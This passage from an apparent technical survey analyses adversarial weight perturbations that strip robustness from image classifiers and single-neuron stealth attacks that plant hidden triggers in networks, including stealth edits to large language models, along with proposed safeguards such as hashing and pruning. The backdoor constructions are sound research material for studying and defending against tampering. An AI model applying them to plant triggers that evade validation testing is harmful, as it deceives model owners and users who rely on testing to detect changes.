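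The trained network's robustness also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal conjectured the averaging result for ReLU networks, and Li and colleagues proved it in a slightly different setting. For K clusters with centres of length 1, the averaging network fails at a distance of about 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. Min and Vidal also conjectured that replacing the ReLU with a normalised power of it, with an exponent of at least 3, makes the units learn individual centres, which raises the distance to about 0.71 for any number of clusters. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow can find a robust classifier on such clusters without adversarial examples or any other added defence.

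## Deep networks and the experiments on image classifiers

Most of the constructions so far use one hidden layer, while practical image classifiers have dozens. In a deep network, the weights in every layer can change at once. Yu and colleagues proved two theorems about how the effects of these changes add up, then searched for adversarial parameters in two trained image classifiers.

### Small changes in many layers

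Our own example, a chain of layers with two units each, shows how the effects build up. The layers have no biases, and every hidden layer copies its two inputs because its weight matrix is the identity. The score for class A is the first unit of the last hidden layer, and the score for class B is always zero. At x₀ = (0.5, 0.5), every hidden unit and the margin of class A equal 0.5. The margin equals the first input entry, so it reaches zero at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from x₀, however many layers there are.

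We now add 0.1 to the first unit's weight on the first entry and subtract 0.1 from its weight on the second, in every hidden layer and in the output weights of class A. At x₀ the two entries are equal, so the changes cancel and every unit keeps its value. But if the entries differ, each layer enlarges the difference by 10%.

| Hidden layers | Length of the margin's gradient (originally 1) | Distance at which the margin reaches zero (originally 0.5) |
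|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 0.05 |

Theorem 4.3 of Yu and colleagues covers much more general networks, but its guarantee is far weaker. The network has L hidden layers of n ReLU units each, has no biases and labels x₀ correctly. Each layer's weight change must give zero when multiplied by the previous layer's values at x₀. Every unit then keeps its value and stays on or off as before, so the scores at x₀ do not change. But when the input moves away from x₀, the values entering each layer also change, and the weight change acts on that difference. This now produces one interaction term for each layer, plus terms that multiply the weight changes of several layers.

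In a network without biases, the margin at x₀ equals the dot product of x₀ with the margin's gradient there. The weight changes leave the margin at x₀ the same, so the change they make to the gradient must be orthogonal to x₀, as in the constructions with one hidden layer.

### Averaging over signs

Yu and colleagues use Lemma 6.2 to show that the gains from different layers do not cancel one another. The lemma relies on the fact that if a weight change is allowed, so is its negative.

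Take two factors, U and V, whose product is the gradient, and let P and Q be changes to them. There are four ways to choose the signs in (U ± P)(V ± Q). Each of the four products is a sum of UV, PV, UQ and PQ with various signs. If we average the squared lengths of the four products, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

‖UV‖² + ‖PV‖² + ‖UQ‖² + ‖PQ‖².

At least one choice of signs gives a value at least as large as the average. The same argument works for the L + 1 weight matrices of a deep network, so some choice of signs makes the squared length of the gradient at least its original value plus the sum of the layers' squared contributions.

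However, the lemma ignores any reinforcement between layers. In the chain with 20 hidden layers, each of the 21 single-layer contributions has a squared length of 0.02. Adding these to the squared length of the original gradient gives a total of 1.42 and a distance of 0.42, while the true values are about 96 and 0.05.

### The bound, and the depth it requires

Theorem 4.3 measures robustness at x₀ by R, the squared margin divided by the squared Euclidean length of the margin's gradient, taking the rival class for which this is smallest. R is the square of the usual estimate of the robustness radius. The theorem has four conditions, all at x₀:

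- C1: The gradient of every class score is shorter than √A.
- C2: In every hidden layer, the gradient of each unit's value with respect to the input is longer than b.
- C3: The difference between any two class scores changes at a rate of more than c, up or down, when any hidden unit's value changes.
- C4: In every hidden layer, for at least one input entry, the list of rates at which the units respond to that entry makes an angle between r and 180° − r with the list of the units' values.

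(The printed condition calls the angle α, but the bound calls it r.) If every weight may change by up to γ, some weight perturbation keeps the label of x₀ and reduces R to at most

R · 4A / (4A + G), where G = γ²[(L − 1)(bc sin r)² + c² + (2b sin r)²].

The three parts of G come from the later hidden layers, the first hidden layer and the output layer. To push R below a chosen level τ, it is enough to have

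L > 1 + 4A(R/τ − 1) / (γbc sin r)².

For realistic constants, this depth is enormous. In the worked example with 10,000 pixels and 200 hidden units, the gradient of the margin has a length of about 0.32, so 4A must be at least 0.1. The rows of W₁ have length 1, the smallest output-weight difference is 0.01, and γ is 0.001. If a deep network has the same constants in every layer and sin r takes its largest value, 1, the formula requires about three billion hidden layers to divide R by 4, which halves the estimated radius.

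The required depth is so large because the proof changes the incoming weights of only one unit per layer and counts only one entry of the resulting gradient. In the first layer of the worked example, this adds at least 10⁻¹⁰ to the squared length of the gradient. The construction for one hidden layer adds 0.16, because it pushes all 200 units in the harmful direction along a vector spread over all the pixels. Changing k active units per layer, with matching signs, would multiply the guaranteed gain of each later hidden layer by k² and divide the required depth by the same factor. With 200 active units, the required depth would fall from three billion layers to 75,000.

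### Do the constants hold as the network deepens?

Taken literally, C2 fails if even one hidden unit is off at x₀, because that unit's gradient is zero. About half the units of a freshly initialised network are off. The proof also misapplies C2, because it needs a lower bound on the column of derivatives in C4, whereas C2 bounds the rows. Both problems disappear if we drop C2 and require the column in C4 to be longer than b. Each layer also needs at least one active unit.

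Yu and colleagues' proof that suitable weight changes exist does not need its assumption that the width is much larger than the depth, which would be awkward for a result about ever deeper networks. They count n(l + 1) equations for layer l, but only n are necessary, one for each unit in the layer, and n² weights can be adjusted to satisfy them.

The corollary requires A, b, c and r to stay fixed as L grows, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose each layer shrinks gradients by 10%. After 50 layers, both b and c have to be about 0.9⁵⁰ of their original size to hold everywhere, so (bc)² is multiplied by 0.9²⁰⁰, while A is multiplied by only 0.9¹⁰⁰. The guaranteed gain per layer, relative to A, is then about 0.00003 of what it was. This loss arises partly because all layers share the same constants. A layer with a small b tends to have a large c, and vice versa, so separate constants for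 each layer would avoid it.

A fixed angle r is harder to justify. Without biases, a hidden layer's values are the sum of the columns of derivatives, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of x₀. If depth makes the columns nearly parallel, the layer's values become nearly parallel to them too, and r shrinks towards zero. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how, in ReLU networks with standard random weights, the angle between the hidden values of two different inputs vanishes as depth grows. That result compares separate inputs instead of derivatives at one input, so it does not refute C4, but it makes a fixed r doubtful for an extremely deep network. Training might strengthen or weaken the effect.

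### A steeper slope does not guarantee an error

Theorem 4.1 produces an input that the altered network misclassifies, whereas Theorem 4.3 only produces a steeper slope at x₀. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls with slope 100, but a unit switches off after a distance of 0.005 and the margin then stays at 0.5. The estimated radius is 1/100 = 0.01, but no input in that direction is misclassified.

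Measurements on trained networks show that the estimate can be poor for individual images. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the estimate greatly underestimates the distance to the boundary, except for points within 0.01 of it. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports both large overestimates and large underestimates, although the average estimate over many inputs was close to the average from a more accurate method. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slopes predict measured vulnerability well.

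In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the estimated radius and the adversarial accuracy are sometimes inconsistent even on average. Before any weight change, the VGG19 classifier has an average estimated radius of 0.0770 and the ResNet56 classifier has one of 0.0194, although ResNet56 has the higher adversarial accuracy. In one test, swapping some of ResNet56's weights reduced its adversarial accuracy from 49% to 26%, but reduced its estimated radius only from 0.0194 to 0.0193.

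### Extending the theorem to a whole dataset

Theorem 4.4 extends the theorem about unused directions to deep networks. It mainly requires that, in every layer, the values for all normal inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Each layer's weight change is zero on that subspace, so the scores do not change for any normal input. Averaging over signs still works, because averaging over the inputs at the same time gives a single choice of signs for all of them. The guaranteed gain again grows in proportion to depth if the sensitivity conditions hold for large enough shares of the inputs.

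The condition is much more restrictive in the hidden layers than at the input. Suppose the data fill a plane, and so span only two input directions, and each of n hidden units switches on or off along a different line in that plane. At most points on each line, only that line's unit has a kink in its response, and the other units cannot cancel it. A weighted sum of the responses can therefore be zero over the whole plane only if all its weights are zero. This means the hidden values span all n dimensions, so no spare directions remain after the first hidden layer. Real networks may have directions that the hidden values barely use, but the theorem does not cover this approximate case, and a small side effect in one layer can grow in the next.

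The theorem's measure of robustness is also easy to lower without affecting most inputs. It divides the average squared margin by the average squared gradient. If every input has a squared gradient of 1 and the weight change raises it to 10,000 for 1% of the inputs, the average rises to about 101. The measure falls by 99%, although the other inputs are as robust as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove the result for the average of the individual radius estimates, and tested it experimentally instead.

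### What happened to two trained classifiers

In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested VGG19 and ResNet56, a 56-layer network with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. They had trained both networks adversarially, with each training step using the most damaging input changes the procedure could find. Ordinary training would have left them with almost no robustness to lose. Each colour value in the input could change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. They estimated adversarial accuracy with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the image in small steps to raise the loss while staying within the bound.

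Each weight could change by at most a fixed percentage of its size so, unlike in the theorems, rescaling a layer does not affect how much change the bound allows. The batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the values inside the network, could change too. Yu and colleagues optimised the weights on 500 correctly classified images, rewarding correct labels on the original images and errors on perturbed ones. They counted an attack as failed if accuracy fell below 90% of its original value. They used random changes of the same size as a baseline.

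The table gives accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy, both in per cent.

| Largest change per weight | VGG19, random | VGG19, optimised | ResNet56, random | ResNet56, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 / 45 | 80 / 45 | 83.1 / 48.5 | 83 / 49 |
| 2% | 80 / 39 | 78 / 38 | 82.9 / 48.0 | 84 / 39 |
| 4% | 80 / 37 | 77 / 30 | 82.7 / 48.0 | 85 / 27 |
| 6% | 79 / 36 | 76 / 22 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86 / 14 |
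| 8% | 78 / 35 | 76 / 10 | 81.7 / 46.6 | 87 / 6 |
| 10% | 78 / 34 | 77 / 8 | 81.0 / 45.5 | 87 / 1 |

At 10%, the optimised change removes nearly all the robustness of both networks. Random changes of the same size leave adversarial accuracy at 34% for VGG19 and 45.5% for ResNet56, so the damage depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. The average estimated radius falls by a factor of 5.4 for VGG19 and 4.4 for ResNet56.

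For VGG19, optimised weight changes of 2% are barely more effective than random ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the network is approximately safe against changes this small. But a random 2% change already lowers adversarial accuracy by six points, and increasing the change to 10% lowers it by only five more. One would expect the damage from random changes to grow slowly at first and then faster. Changes to the batch-normalisation layers may explain some of the early loss, but the experiments do not separate their effect from that of changes to the other weights.

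For small γ, the adversarial rate of the optimised changes rises roughly in proportion to γ, then levels off. The guarantee in Theorem 4.3 grows only as γ², because averaging over signs removes the part proportional to γ. The optimiser evidently found changes that reinforce one another, whereas the proof involves no search for them.

Yu and colleagues also tried an attack that swaps pairs of weights within a layer, which leaves the set of weight values unchanged. They swapped about 1% of the entries in each of several matrices. In VGG19, random swaps in 16 matrices clearly failed because they reduced accuracy to 57%, while optimised swaps kept it at 74% and reduced adversarial accuracy to 22%. In ResNet56, optimised swaps in 20 matrices left 78% accuracy and 18% adversarial accuracy. With 30 matrices, the figures were 72% and 9%. The paper lists this result as a success, although 72% is less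 than 90% of the original 83%.

### Does the weight change undo adversarial training?

ResNet56's accuracy rises from 83% to 87% as it loses its robustness. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy, so the simplest explanation is that the weight change partly undoes this training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that the reduction is substantial. The weight change moves ResNet56 towards the results of ordinary training. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, an ordinarily trained network has an accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial accuracy of zero.

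Fine-tuning can have the same effect without an attacker. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked accuracy and robustness under seven fine-tuning methods on five datasets. Both improved at first, but robustness later fell as the networks gained accuracy by relying on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

VGG19 fits this explanation less well, because its accuracy drops from 80% to 77%. The 2022 preprint lacks a useful control, which would be to fine-tune both networks on ordinary images within the same 10% bound, without rewarding errors on perturbed images. If robustness fell nearly as far, the result would mostly show how fragile the benefit of adversarial training is.

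In either case, the experiment on ResNet56 does not isolate the mechanism in the theorems. In the theorems, the scores on normal inputs stay exactly the same and all the damage comes from interaction terms. In the experiment, accuracy rose by four points, so at least 4% of the images received a different label. The experiment does show that a modest weight change can remove robustness without a drop in accuracy that would reveal it, which is what the definition of adversarial parameters requires.

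Training can also produce this pattern by itself. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared adversarially trained networks at their most robust point with the same networks at the end of training. Depending on the training method, 10.21% or 7.32% of the test images had lost their robustness by the end, which the paper attributes to a smaller robust margin on images that the network still classifies correctly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a more sudden failure of adversarial training. Without a safeguard, two of four training runs on CIFAR-10 kept a robust accuracy of about 51% and the other two collapsed. The average over the four runs was 29.1%, which implies about 7.5% for the collapsed runs.

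*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had earlier found a similar mismatch along paths through weight space that connect two trained networks. The loss on adversarial inputs can rise to a barrier partway along such a path even when the ordinary loss stays low throughout.

### One image, or one class, at a time

Weight changes aimed at a single image are far more effective. Yu and colleagues took 100 test images that VGG19 classified correctly and for which ten steps of projected gradient descent found no adversarial input within 8/255. They computed a separate weight change for each image. At 2%, all 100 images were still classified correctly, but none remained robust. The average estimated radius fell from 0.078 to 0.016, about half the input bound. The counts were the same for ResNet56, and its estimated radius fell from 0.057 to 0.008.

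The contrast with the whole-dataset result at 2%, where VGG19 kept an adversarial accuracy of 38%, agrees with the theory, because a weight change for one image has to preserve the scores at only one point. But the test measured only the labels of the targeted images, not the effect of each weight change on the rest of the dataset. Some of the changes may have moved the boundary closer to the targeted image at the expense of other images, as a bias change did in the two-input network.

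Another test aimed to cause a weight fault rather than a loss of robustness, making the network misclassify one class outright while treating the other nine normally. A 2% weight change cut VGG19's accuracy on the chosen class to 11%, with 77% accuracy on the others. At 10%, accuracy on the chosen class was 1%, while the others had an accuracy of 80% and an adversarial accuracy of 45%, the same as the original network's overall figures. ResNet56 was less affected at 2%, with 52% accuracy on the chosen class, but also fell to 1% at 10%. Causing ordinary errors in one class thus took a smaller weight change than causing a general loss of robustness, but checking accuracy class by class would reveal the errors.

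### Depth helps, width hardly matters

Yu and colleagues tested the role of depth by adding layers to VGG19 and allowing weight changes of 4%. The second-to-last column gives the adversarial rate using adversarial accuracy, and the last column gives it using the estimated radius.

| Layers added | Accuracy, before and after | Adversarial accuracy, before and after | Rate (adversarial accuracy) | Rate (estimated radius) |
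|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 77% | 45%, 30% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 80%, 78% | 47%, 32% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 78%, 75% | 44%, 27% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 79%, 73% | 43%, 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 76%, 71% | 44%, 19% | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Yu and colleagues regard this trend as confirmation of their theorems for deep networks. The trend is in the direction they predicted, but the theorems guarantee almost nothing at 51 layers, so they cannot explain the size of the effect. Compounding over layers, as in the two-unit chain, is a more plausible cause. The deeper networks also lose more ordinary accuracy, five or six points instead of three, which explains part of the drop in adversarial accuracy. There is no random baseline for the deeper networks, and random changes also compound over layers, so some of the extra damage might occur without any optimisation.

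Width had little effect, even though the theorem for one hidden layer depends on it. In the experiment, the estimated radius shrank by a factor of 1.60 at the original width and 1.58 at 2.5 times the width. The estimate for layers with random weights would predict a visible difference, because the slope grows by a factor of 1 + ρ√n₁. For a layer of 512 units, the largest convolutional width in VGG19, a 4% change gives a factor of 1.9, and widening the layer 2.5 times raises this to 2.4.

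There are at least two possible reasons. The extra width may be largely redundant, as Yu and colleagues suggest, in which case the assumption of random weights is wrong for trained networks. The search may also have missed the most damaging changes, because an optimiser gives only a lower bound on a network's vulnerability and a wider network has more weights to search.

### How far the evidence extends

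Each error counted after the weight changes is an actual misclassified image, so the adversarial accuracies of 8% and 1% are upper bounds. A stronger input attack could lower them further, but it could also lower the starting accuracies of 45% and 49%, which would make the drop smaller.

Those starting values were modest even in 2022. Yu and colleagues describe them as about the state of the art for these two architectures, but by 2021 a much larger network had reached 66.56% on RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks. By April 2026 the best result was 73.71%, from a network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It is not known whether a 10% weight change would also remove the robustness of such a network. In the abstract of their 2023 conference version, Yu and colleagues report significant drops for networks trained with various robust methods and evaluated with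 various attacks, which partly addresses the concern about relying on one training method and one attack.

We found no replication of the CIFAR-10 experiments from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies measure accuracy after weight changes, but not whether a network loses robustness while its accuracy stays intact. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, cite the result of Yu and colleagues but flip bits in the stored parameters of small malware detectors. Their neural networks mostly lost accuracy gradually, and overwriting much of the stored information had little effect on performance. An accuracy test could therefore miss some weight changes, but Raghapur and Stamp did not test whether robustness changed.

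*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a three-layer network for MNIST more sensitive to weights stuck at zero. The results varied so much between runs that the paper takes them as evidence of the effect's direction but not its exact size. If adversarial training has the same effect on larger networks, the adversarially trained classifiers that Yu and colleagues chose may be unusually sensitive to weight changes in general.

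## Changing a single neuron

The weight changes in the experiments of Yu and colleagues were small and affected the whole network. A stealth attack changes a single hidden unit, sometimes by a large amount, and leaves the other units alone. The new or altered unit adds

D · ReLU(w·x − b)

to a class score. Here x is the list of values that the unit receives, called its features. They can be the pixels themselves or the output of an earlier layer. The number D is the gain.

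The equation w·x = b describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a plane. The unit's value is zero on one side of the hyperplane and grows in proportion to the distance from it on the other. If all the validation inputs lie on the zero side and one chosen input, the trigger, lies on the other, the unit changes the network's output for the trigger but not for any validation input. The third hidden unit of the two-input network, ReLU(t − 0.5), could act as a backdoor for the same reason. Unlike the earlier constructions for whole datasets, this one works even if the data span every direction, as long as they all lie on the zero side.

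### Separating one point from many

In high dimension, a hyperplane can usually cut off a single point from the middle of a cloud, whereas in three dimensions a plane usually cannot. This is a consequence of concentration of measure. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, credits Gorban and Tyukin with proving it in 2017 for random points with independent, symmetrically distributed coordinates. A 2021 result by Grechuk and colleagues covers other distributions, including clustered ones.

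For their 2020 theorem, Tyukin and colleagues let the validation set be any M points in a ball of radius 1 and draw only the trigger at random, uniformly from the ball. The hyperplane is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the trigger and passes just short of the trigger. A validation point y then ends up on the trigger's side only if the trigger lies in a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre to y. The smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most 2^(−n) of the large one. Adding this up over all the validation points gives a success probability of at least

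1 − M · 2^(−n).

For M = 10,000, the lower bound is about 99% at n = 20, but at n = 10 it is about −8.8 and therefore uninformative. The probability is over the choice of trigger, so the bound holds for any validation set in the ball that the owner chooses independently of the trigger. Tyukin and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to expose the change unless the owner runs on the order of 2^n tests.

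The bound holds only in the limit of an infinitely steep unit. A finite slope requires a gap between the validation points and the trigger. If the gap starts at a fraction γ of the distance from the centre to the trigger, the bound becomes 1 − M/(2γ)^n. At n = 20, this is 92% for γ = 0.9 and 98.8% for γ = 0.99, but γ = 0.99 needs a slope ten times as steep to change the score by the same amount.

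### What the 2021 theorems add

The three theorems that Tyukin and colleagues proved in 2021 rest on two main assumptions. First, the attacker knows a radius R that contains the features of the whole validation set. Tyukin and colleagues note in the published version that such a radius can be calculated if the pixels have a fixed range and the weights of the earlier layers are known. Second, the feature space is reachable, meaning that for every point on a certain sphere in it, some input has features close to that point. A ReLU layer can violate this assumption because its outputs are never negative and many of them are zero. Restricting the trigger to fewer directions can restore reachability, but this lowers the dimension.

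In Theorem 1, the trigger's features lie at a distance of about δR from the centre. The closer they are to the edge of the ball, the smaller the piece that the hyperplane cuts off, so the success probability can approach 1 in any fixed dimension. This again requires a steeper unit. For n = 10 and M = 10,000, where the 2020 bound gives no guarantee, the new bound gives 96% if γδ = 0.95 and the trigger has exactly the intended features.

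Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for a trigger whose features lie near those of a chosen target input. The unit always outputs zero at the target, so the target keeps its original scores.

Both bounds weaken quickly if the trigger's features only approximate the intended ones. Theorem 3 tolerates larger errors by treating the validation set as random, and it also allows the trigger's features to differ from the target's in only a few directions. The table gives the guaranteed success probabilities that Tyukin and colleagues calculated for 200 features and 2,500 validation inputs, with the error expressed as a fraction of the intended distance between the trigger and the target in feature space.

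| Error | Theorems 1 and 2 | Theorem 3, 200 directions | Theorem 3, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no guarantee | 14.8% | 44.4% |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% | 66.9% |

Theorem 3 makes a strong assumption about the data. All the features must lie in a ball of radius R/2, and the probability that an input's features fall in a smaller ball of radius r must be at most C(2r/R)^n. With the values in the table, where C = 100, a ball of half the full radius can contain at most about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ of the probability, which rules out any tight cluster. Trained classifiers tend to group images of the same class together, so the assumption may fail for them.

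### Experiments on two image datasets

Tyukin and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They counted an attack as successful only if the new unit's output was exactly zero on every validation image. This is stricter than requiring that no label changes.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a residual network with 87.56% test accuracy and a validation set of 1,000 images. Adding one unit succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. The unit received 128 features, but on average only about nine were nonzero for a given image, so the effective dimension was much lower.

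On MNIST, with a validation set of about 2,475 images, adding a unit succeeded in all 20 attempts and replacing an existing unit succeeded in 17. When Tyukin and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 39 dimensions, the successes fell to 10 and 8 out of 20. Doubling the distance between trigger and target in feature space brought them back to 20 and 17. This fits the theory, in which a more distant trigger can compensate for a lower dimension.

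However, the theorems' bounds are too loose to explain these success rates. For the first MNIST attack, Theorem 2 limits the chance that a given validation image activates the unit to 15.6%, so the combined bound for just seven images exceeds 100%. Even if the trigger had exactly the intended features, the limit would be 0.049% per image, which still adds up to more than 100% over 2,475 images. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every image as if its features lay at the edge of the ball.

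Replacing a unit also removes whatever the old one did. A late layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 128 units, and Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 of them without changing any of the network's answers on the validation set. They also trained 100 MNIST networks at each of five widths. Removing the unit that seemed least important had no effect on the validation answers in over 90% of the networks with 400 units in the layer, and in over 60% of those with 10.

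### Close in features or close in pixels

Theorem 2 places the trigger near the target in feature space, but the two images may not look alike. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to their targets even though their features were markedly different. The MNIST triggers resembled their targets but were noticeably different. The original networks gave 14 of the 20 MNIST triggers the same label as their targets, so most of these images were not ordinary adversarial inputs. Tyukin and colleagues leave open how to find triggers whose pixels are closer to those of their targets. Their results therefore do not establish a loss of local robustness.

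A single unit can cause such a loss if it takes the pixels as its inputs. In the worked example with 10,000 pixels, 200 hidden units and a margin of 1, let v now be a random pattern of 1s and −1s, so that for ε = 0.03 the input x₀ + εv is at a Euclidean distance of 3 from x₀. Suppose we change one of the 200 units so that its weights are 0.01 with the signs of v, and its hyperplane crosses the line from x₀ to x₀ + εv two thirds of the way along. The unit is then zero at x₀ and has a value of 1 at x₀ + εv. If its output weight to the rival class exceeds the one to the correct class by 1.1, the margin at x₀ + εv falls to about −0.1. Removing the unit's old contribution changes the margin by at most 0.015.

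The unit also stays inactive on ordinary images. If an image's pixels typically differ from those of x₀ by 0.35, the probability that it activates the unit is below 10⁻⁷ by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that any of 10,000 such images activates the unit is below 0.1%. But adding εv to one of these images activates the unit at least 98% of the time. The altered network is therefore fragile at many images of the correct class, not just at x₀. As in the two-input network, the change is both a backdoor and a case of adversarial parameters.

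The table compares this with the earlier change to the same example, which was spread over all the units.

| | Spread over all units | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights that change | 2,000,000 | about 5,000 |
| Largest change to a first-layer weight | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Largest change to any weight or bias | 0.001 | about 2.5 (the bias) |
| Frobenius norm of the first-layer change | 1.41 | about 1.41 |
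| Spectral norm of the first-layer change | 1.41 | about 1.41 |

The spread-out change is small in the max norm, and the single-unit change is small in the L₀ norm, which counts the altered weights. Both changes have a larger spectral norm than W₁, whose spectral norm is 1.14.

The required gain depends on the gap between the data and the trigger. In our example, the score can rise gradually, over a distance of 1. In the MNIST experiments, the chosen settings required the score to rise by 50 over a distance of about R/60. The unit's slope was therefore about 3,000/R, whether it came from large incoming weights or a large D. A max-norm bound on the weights could rule out such a unit, but a bound on the number of altered weights would not.

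### Intrinsic dimension and language models

The number of features can be a poor guide to how easily a hyperplane separates them, as the sparse CIFAR-10 features suggest. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, replaced this number with a measure of how separable the data are. Draw two feature vectors x and y at random, and let P be the probability that (x − y)·y is at least some threshold t. With t = 0, this is the probability that x lies on or beyond the hyperplane that passes through y at right angles to y. The intrinsic dimension is

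−1 − log₂ P.

For points spread uniformly over an n-dimensional ball, P is 2^(−n−1) at t = 0, so the intrinsic dimension equals n. If the data cluster together, the intrinsic dimension is lower, however many features there are. The published dimension estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are of a different quantity.

In a language model, the trigger is a prompt, and one altered unit detects its features. Sutton and colleagues proved that a random prompt activates the unit with a probability of at most

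2^(−(1 + d)/2),

where d is the intrinsic dimension at a threshold slightly below zero. The division by 2 has a geometric reason. The models scale their features to lie on a sphere, up to a fixed stretch and shift, so two prompts that both activate the unit must be close to the trigger and therefore to each other. The probability that two random prompts both activate it, which is the square of the probability for one, is thus at most 2^(−(1 + d)). An intrinsic dimension of 39 limits false activations to about one in a million prompts. A second theorem gives the same kind of bound for a fixed prompt and a random trigger, such as a prompt with random typing errors.

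Sutton and colleagues tested Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b, making 1,000 separate changes for each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the same set activated the altered unit. Changes in the early layers, which had a lower intrinsic dimension, were less selective, as the theory predicts. The intrinsic dimension was usually far below the number of features, so Sutton and colleagues suggest that training influences how vulnerable a model is.

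These models do not use ReLU units, and for very negative inputs their activation functions are close to zero but not exactly zero. The output on other prompts therefore stays nearly the same. Replacing a unit also had a small effect, and in later layers this effect accounted for most of the change in the model's other responses.

Measuring a high intrinsic dimension takes a lot of data. Sutton and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. With a sample of this size, they could not reliably measure an intrinsic dimension above about 27, so the strongest guarantee they could give was roughly one false activation in 14,000 prompts.

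The method also has legitimate uses. In language models, it was originally meant to correct individual wrong answers without retraining. Sutton and colleagues point out that models that are easier to correct this way are also easier to attack. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used similar detector units to watermark image models and to make them unusable without a secret image patch. In the watermarking experiments, no ordinary image activated a detector more strongly than its trigger did.

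They also proved two new bounds on false activations, which they say also apply to stealth attacks. One depends on the spread of the features and, for a fixed total variance, falls roughly like 1/n. It falls much more slowly than the exponential bounds but doesn't require the data to lie within a known radius. The other uses only the number of false activations in a sample. If there are none among 2,000 independent inputs, the bound is about 4.3%. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) extended the approach to AI agents, with a theorem on when replaced units can produce a chosen output while preserving normal behaviour.

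### Proposed safeguards

Tyukin and colleagues propose four safeguards in their 2021 paper. The first is to make vulnerable layers narrower and the network deeper, which lowers the dimension of the feature space. This weakens the guarantee that an attack will succeed for a given gain, but Theorem 1 still allows success in any fixed dimension if the unit is steep enough. The success rate of the MNIST attacks with fewer than 40 dimensions also recovered once the trigger was further from its target. The safeguard would therefore also need a limit on the unit's slope.

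The second safeguard is to make suitable triggers require a lot of computation to find, for example by hiding or randomising the gradients that guide the search. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that hiding gradients does not always stop an attacker.

The third defence is to prune redundant units, so that an attacker cannot replace one without affecting normal performance. Narrower layers helped with this in the MNIST experiments, where removing a unit from a small layer often did more damage. Pruning after an attack is less reliable. Sutton et al. (2025) note that a detector can share a unit with the network's normal computation, so removing the unit also removes part of that computation.

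The last proposal is to compare a hash of the network, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hash of a trusted copy. A cryptographic hash of all the weights would reveal a change to even one of them, including changes that are cryptographically undetectable without the original. The comparison cannot help if the attacker altered the network before anyone made the trusted copy.

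## Networks that are fragile before anyone changes them

The earlier constructions make a locally robust network fragile, so how much fragility a weight change adds depends on how robust the network already was. Networks with random weights, and networks whose weights have barely moved from a random start during training, have little robustness to lose.

The networks below have a single output f(x), whose sign is the label.

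### A random linear function

An input x with d entries of typical size 1 has length √d. If f(x) = w·x and the entries of w are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, the output is Gaussian with variance 1 for every d. The slope of f in its steepest direction is ‖w‖, the length of w, which is also about 1. The shortest input change that flips the sign of the output therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, which is about 0.8 on average.

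For d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so a change of 0.8% of its length typically flips the label. A 2% change is enough for 95% of random weight vectors. The typical change is about 0.01 per pixel when spread evenly over the pixels.

A random w is nearly orthogonal to x, so the output is small, but a change to the input can be aligned with w. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a change of order ‖x‖/√d is also necessary for most random w. A relative change of order 1/√d is therefore the benchmark for nonlinear networks.

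### Why random ReLU networks behave the same way

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, explain when the linear argument also applies to ReLU networks. If the input moves by u, the output changes by u·∇f(x), with an error of at most ‖u‖ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance. The argument therefore holds if the output is of order 1, the gradient's length is not much less than 1, and the gradient barely changes over a distance of order 1.

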